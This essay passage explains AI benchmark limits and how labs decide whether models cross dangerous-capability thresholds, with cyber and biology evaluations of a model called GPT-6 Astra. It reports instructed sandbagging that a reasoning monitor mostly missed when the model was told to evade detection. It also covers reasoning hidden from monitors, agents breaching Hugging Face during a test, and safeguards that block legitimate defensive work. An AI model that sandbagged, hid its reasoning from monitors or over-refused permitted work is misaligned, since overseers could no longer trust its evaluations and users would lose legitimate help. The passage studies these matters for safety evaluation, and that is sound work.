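| GDPval | Computer-based tasks in 44 occupations | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in 23 fields | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPx | Fields where advanced AI may be most valuable | 12% (best model at launch, November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in 55 sub-industries | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026) |

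These percentages can't be averaged into a measure of how much work AI can do, because the tests differ in difficulty and marking as well as subject. The scoring rule alone can make a big difference. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9% on the same tasks.

Broad tests can also rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 is well ahead on Epoch AI's tests. The paper also calls it a mistake to choose tasks by each industry's share of the economy, as GDPval does. That is right if the aim is to track where the best models are most valuable, but a government that wanted to know how many jobs AI could affect would have good reason to include real estate and government work.

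None of these tests covers all paid work. Tests built from freelance projects with a written brief leave out most of what a teacher or a plumber does, and even an office worker spends much of the day on work that couldn't be packaged as a project. A 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of remote work, let alone of all work.

### When scores understate ability

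Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have the wrong stored answer, a system that answers everything correctly will score 95% and appear to fail one task in 20. Tests that reject working solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did, have the same effect.

A model can also lose marks by refusing to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with a setting that passed any refused question to Claude Opus 4.8. This combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, so Opus 4.8 had supplied the right answers to about 38% of the questions. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts refusals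 as wrong answers. The lower score is still the relevant one for a chemist who needs an answer from Fable 5 itself.

Weak prompting can have an equally large effect. Google's PaLM solved about 18% of GSM8K's problems when its prompt contained example questions with only their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues added the reasoning to those examples, and the same model solved about 57%. A test that used only the first prompt would have badly underestimated PaLM.

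Poor tools can hide ability too, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The Center for AI Safety tries to avoid this on the Remote Labor Index by giving models a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also has a second AI agent criticise each piece of work so that the first can revise it, which improved results because models tend to be too optimistic about their own work. In Epoch AI's test, models had only one attempt and no help from people. Hong and colleagues note that work that falls short of their standard can still help if somebody checks and corrects it, so a model that passes none of the 11 tasks might still save its users time.

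Careful testers can reduce these problems, but when a model fails a task, they can't rule out that it would have succeeded with a better prompt or tool. Only a genuine success settles whether the model can do the task. This matters especially for dangerous abilities, where underestimating a model could lead to harm. An employer deciding whether to buy a model would probably learn most from a trial with the tools, budget and amount of supervision that the employer will actually provide.

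## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed when tests run out

Before an AI company releases a model, it has to decide whether the model can do certain dangerous things, and it can't wait until perfect tests exist. The companies' safety policies therefore set thresholds of ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, includes thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Under that policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it considers its models' abilities together with their safeguards. It also publishes a system card, a long document on testing and risks, with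 each new model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests meant to warn the company before a model reaches one.

### From a threshold's wording to a decision

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and the rating is for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" (hardened systems have extra protection against attack). It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

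OpenAI first ran automated tests. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 known flaws, Astra scored 100%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. But the flaws were public, so Astra's training data might have included them. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw but succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Memory may not explain all of the drop from 100%, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is much closer to the wording of the threshold than any score on known flaws.

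OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from expert-supervised trials in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas, in keeping with the words "without human intervention". Astra got past the operating system's protections within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to get past the browser's, and the experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and Astra succeeded after another 12 hours.

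On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

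The rating is still open to some dispute. Two targets are not obviously "many", and a person had to notice that the first browser was the wrong one. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's confirmed successes outweigh those failures unless Irregular uses a stricter meaning of "hardened".

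### Why a failure proves less than a success

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing one may only reflect a weak prompt, a missing tool or too little time. OpenAI therefore calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts would fail all 20 attempts in a test about 90% of the time. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

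A model's failure on a test is more reassuring if the test was likely to reveal the ability. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their tests would reveal it nine times in ten, a failure should lower their estimate to about 9%. If the tests would reveal it only three times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. A company that wants to rule out an ability therefore needs evidence that its tests would probably reveal it, as well as a low score.

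Refusals are among the easier causes of failure to correct for, but correcting for them can change the result. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of whether it could help a novice with laboratory work and based the pass marks on experts' scores.

| Subject of the test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
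| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On hands-on knowledge, Astra fails by the first score and passes by the second. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% here. Counting refusals as correct shows the most that they could have lowered the score, but the model's ability could be higher still, because better prompting might also correct some of its wrong answers.

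Astra passed three of the four tests after this adjustment, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. The pass marks are also less exact than they look. The 36.4% mark, for example, is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists, so one or two unusually good or bad performances could have moved it a lot.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Astra fell short of the mark on all four current tests. On one, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. The lack of improvement is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI set the marks for the other three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that this was difficult. It concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical", which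 is a firm conclusion given that the four scores are only lower bounds on the model's ability.

### Models that hold back

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size could easily take a model below a pass mark.

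OpenAI also had a monitor, another AI system, read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had got wrong on purpose. It caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

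Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they are not evidence that it held back in its real tests. Its ability to hide what it is doing also seems limited. OpenAI asked it to solve long mathematics problems secretly while it wrote code, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected this.

Models may be getting better at reasoning without writing it down, which would leave less for a monitor to read. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how well models do mathematics without written reasoning. Astra's time horizon was about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

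Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of the further argument a company needs. It considers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The first of its eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This layout at least lets critics see which claim they would have to attack.

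### What replaces a saturated test

Easy tests used to provide a simple argument for safety. If a model couldn't solve basic hacking exercises, it was very unlikely to break into a hardened browser. Once models can solve the exercises, this argument no longer works.

OpenAI has retired two sets of hacking exercises used for the High threshold, because models had saturated them. It may drop two of the four laboratory tests for the same reason. It is also replacing two tests of biological design that had other faults. In one, early versions of the model could infer how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test's software. Astra scored 0% on this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, a drop that is hard to explain as a loss of ability. The other test marked answers against another AI model's predictions, so a system could gain marks by copying that model's mistakes.

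OpenAI now tests for AI self-improvement partly with problems from its own work. One test uses 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below the test's mark for High, and OpenAI also rated it below High overall. The test is probably a better guide to research ability than exam questions, but Astra is only nine bugs away from a perfect score.

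Companies also rely on people's judgement. Anthropic supplemented automated tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model with user trials, a survey of its staff, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. In one biological exercise, 32 participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 27 of them said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model.

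However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging whether an idea was new. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, its second biology threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it, and describes the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes". The complaint is reasonable, because the participants' answers suggest that the model helps a great deal, while the feasibility scores suggest the help doesn't yet lead to workable plans. A company can justify either verdict with such evidence unless it decides beforehand how much each kind counts.

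### Measuring the company instead of the model

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about another threshold, on the automation of AI research. One way to investigate this is to check whether research at the company has sped up, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied staff surveys and data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

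METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. If a policy set its threshold at a doubling, the choice of analysis could decide whether the threshold had been crossed. Estimates of acceleration also need a capability scale with equal steps, which benchmarks don't reliably provide.

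In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, since an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

### Acting when an ability can't be ruled out

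A company can wait for proof that a model is dangerous, or it can add safeguards as soon as it can't rule the danger out. The case for precaution is that waiting too long could do far more harm than adding safeguards that weren't needed. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay to add safeguards. If the delay would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the attack is above 1 in 1,000, and testers can rarely show that a risk is that small.

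OpenAI began its precautions for Astra 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. If it had waited, staff would have spent those weeks using a model with critical abilities under weaker controls. Even testing can be dangerous. Before Astra's release, other AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

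Precaution has drawbacks besides lost sales. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security. At launch, Astra would help defenders review and repair code but would not write the demonstration attacks they use to confirm that a flaw is real, so some flaws may go unfixed for longer.

Precautionary thresholds may also become less useful as tests saturate. If companies can rule out fewer and fewer abilities, every new model will trigger the same threshold, and the threshold won't help anyone decide which models need extra care. This problem is a good reason to build harder tests, but it doesn't make the models that trigger the threshold any safer.

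A more serious objection is that the company judges itself. OpenAI chooses the tests and pass marks, and its leadership decides, on the advice of an internal group, whether the safeguards are good enough. In its August risk report, Anthropic announced changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Experience can be a good reason to revise a threshold, but a company also benefits if its models stay below one. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

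OpenAI rated Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This is some evidence that companies don't always choose the rating that suits them, but a Critical rating is also publicity for a model's power.

Outside assessors can help, as METR's partial disagreement with Anthropic shows. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore can't see enough of it to decide which organisation is right. The AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent.

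### Why a narrow threshold is easier to test

A single confirmed success can show that a model can break into a particular hardened browser, but no number of successes can show that it can do everything a person can. A successful attack is also easier to recognise than general intelligence, because a computer can often check whether the attack worked. OpenAI's threshold specifies the kind of task, the kind of target and how much human help is allowed, so it already meets much of what the relative view requires.

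This advantage disappears when a company wants to show that a model is below the threshold. The claim that a model can't do something covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try, so it is nearly as open-ended as a claim of general intelligence.

A threshold that refers to "many" systems covers more than testers can try, so they have to generalise from a sample. In biology, they can't safely run the real test, so they have to use harmless substitutes. OpenAI says one of its substitutes is less relevant to real threats than the problem it represents, so a score on it is only indirect evidence of danger.

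The threshold for AI research is probably the closest to general intelligence, because research requires many different abilities, from fixing bugs to choosing which questions are worth asking. A model could be excellent at fixing bugs but poor at choosing questions, and a company would then have to decide how much each ability counts.
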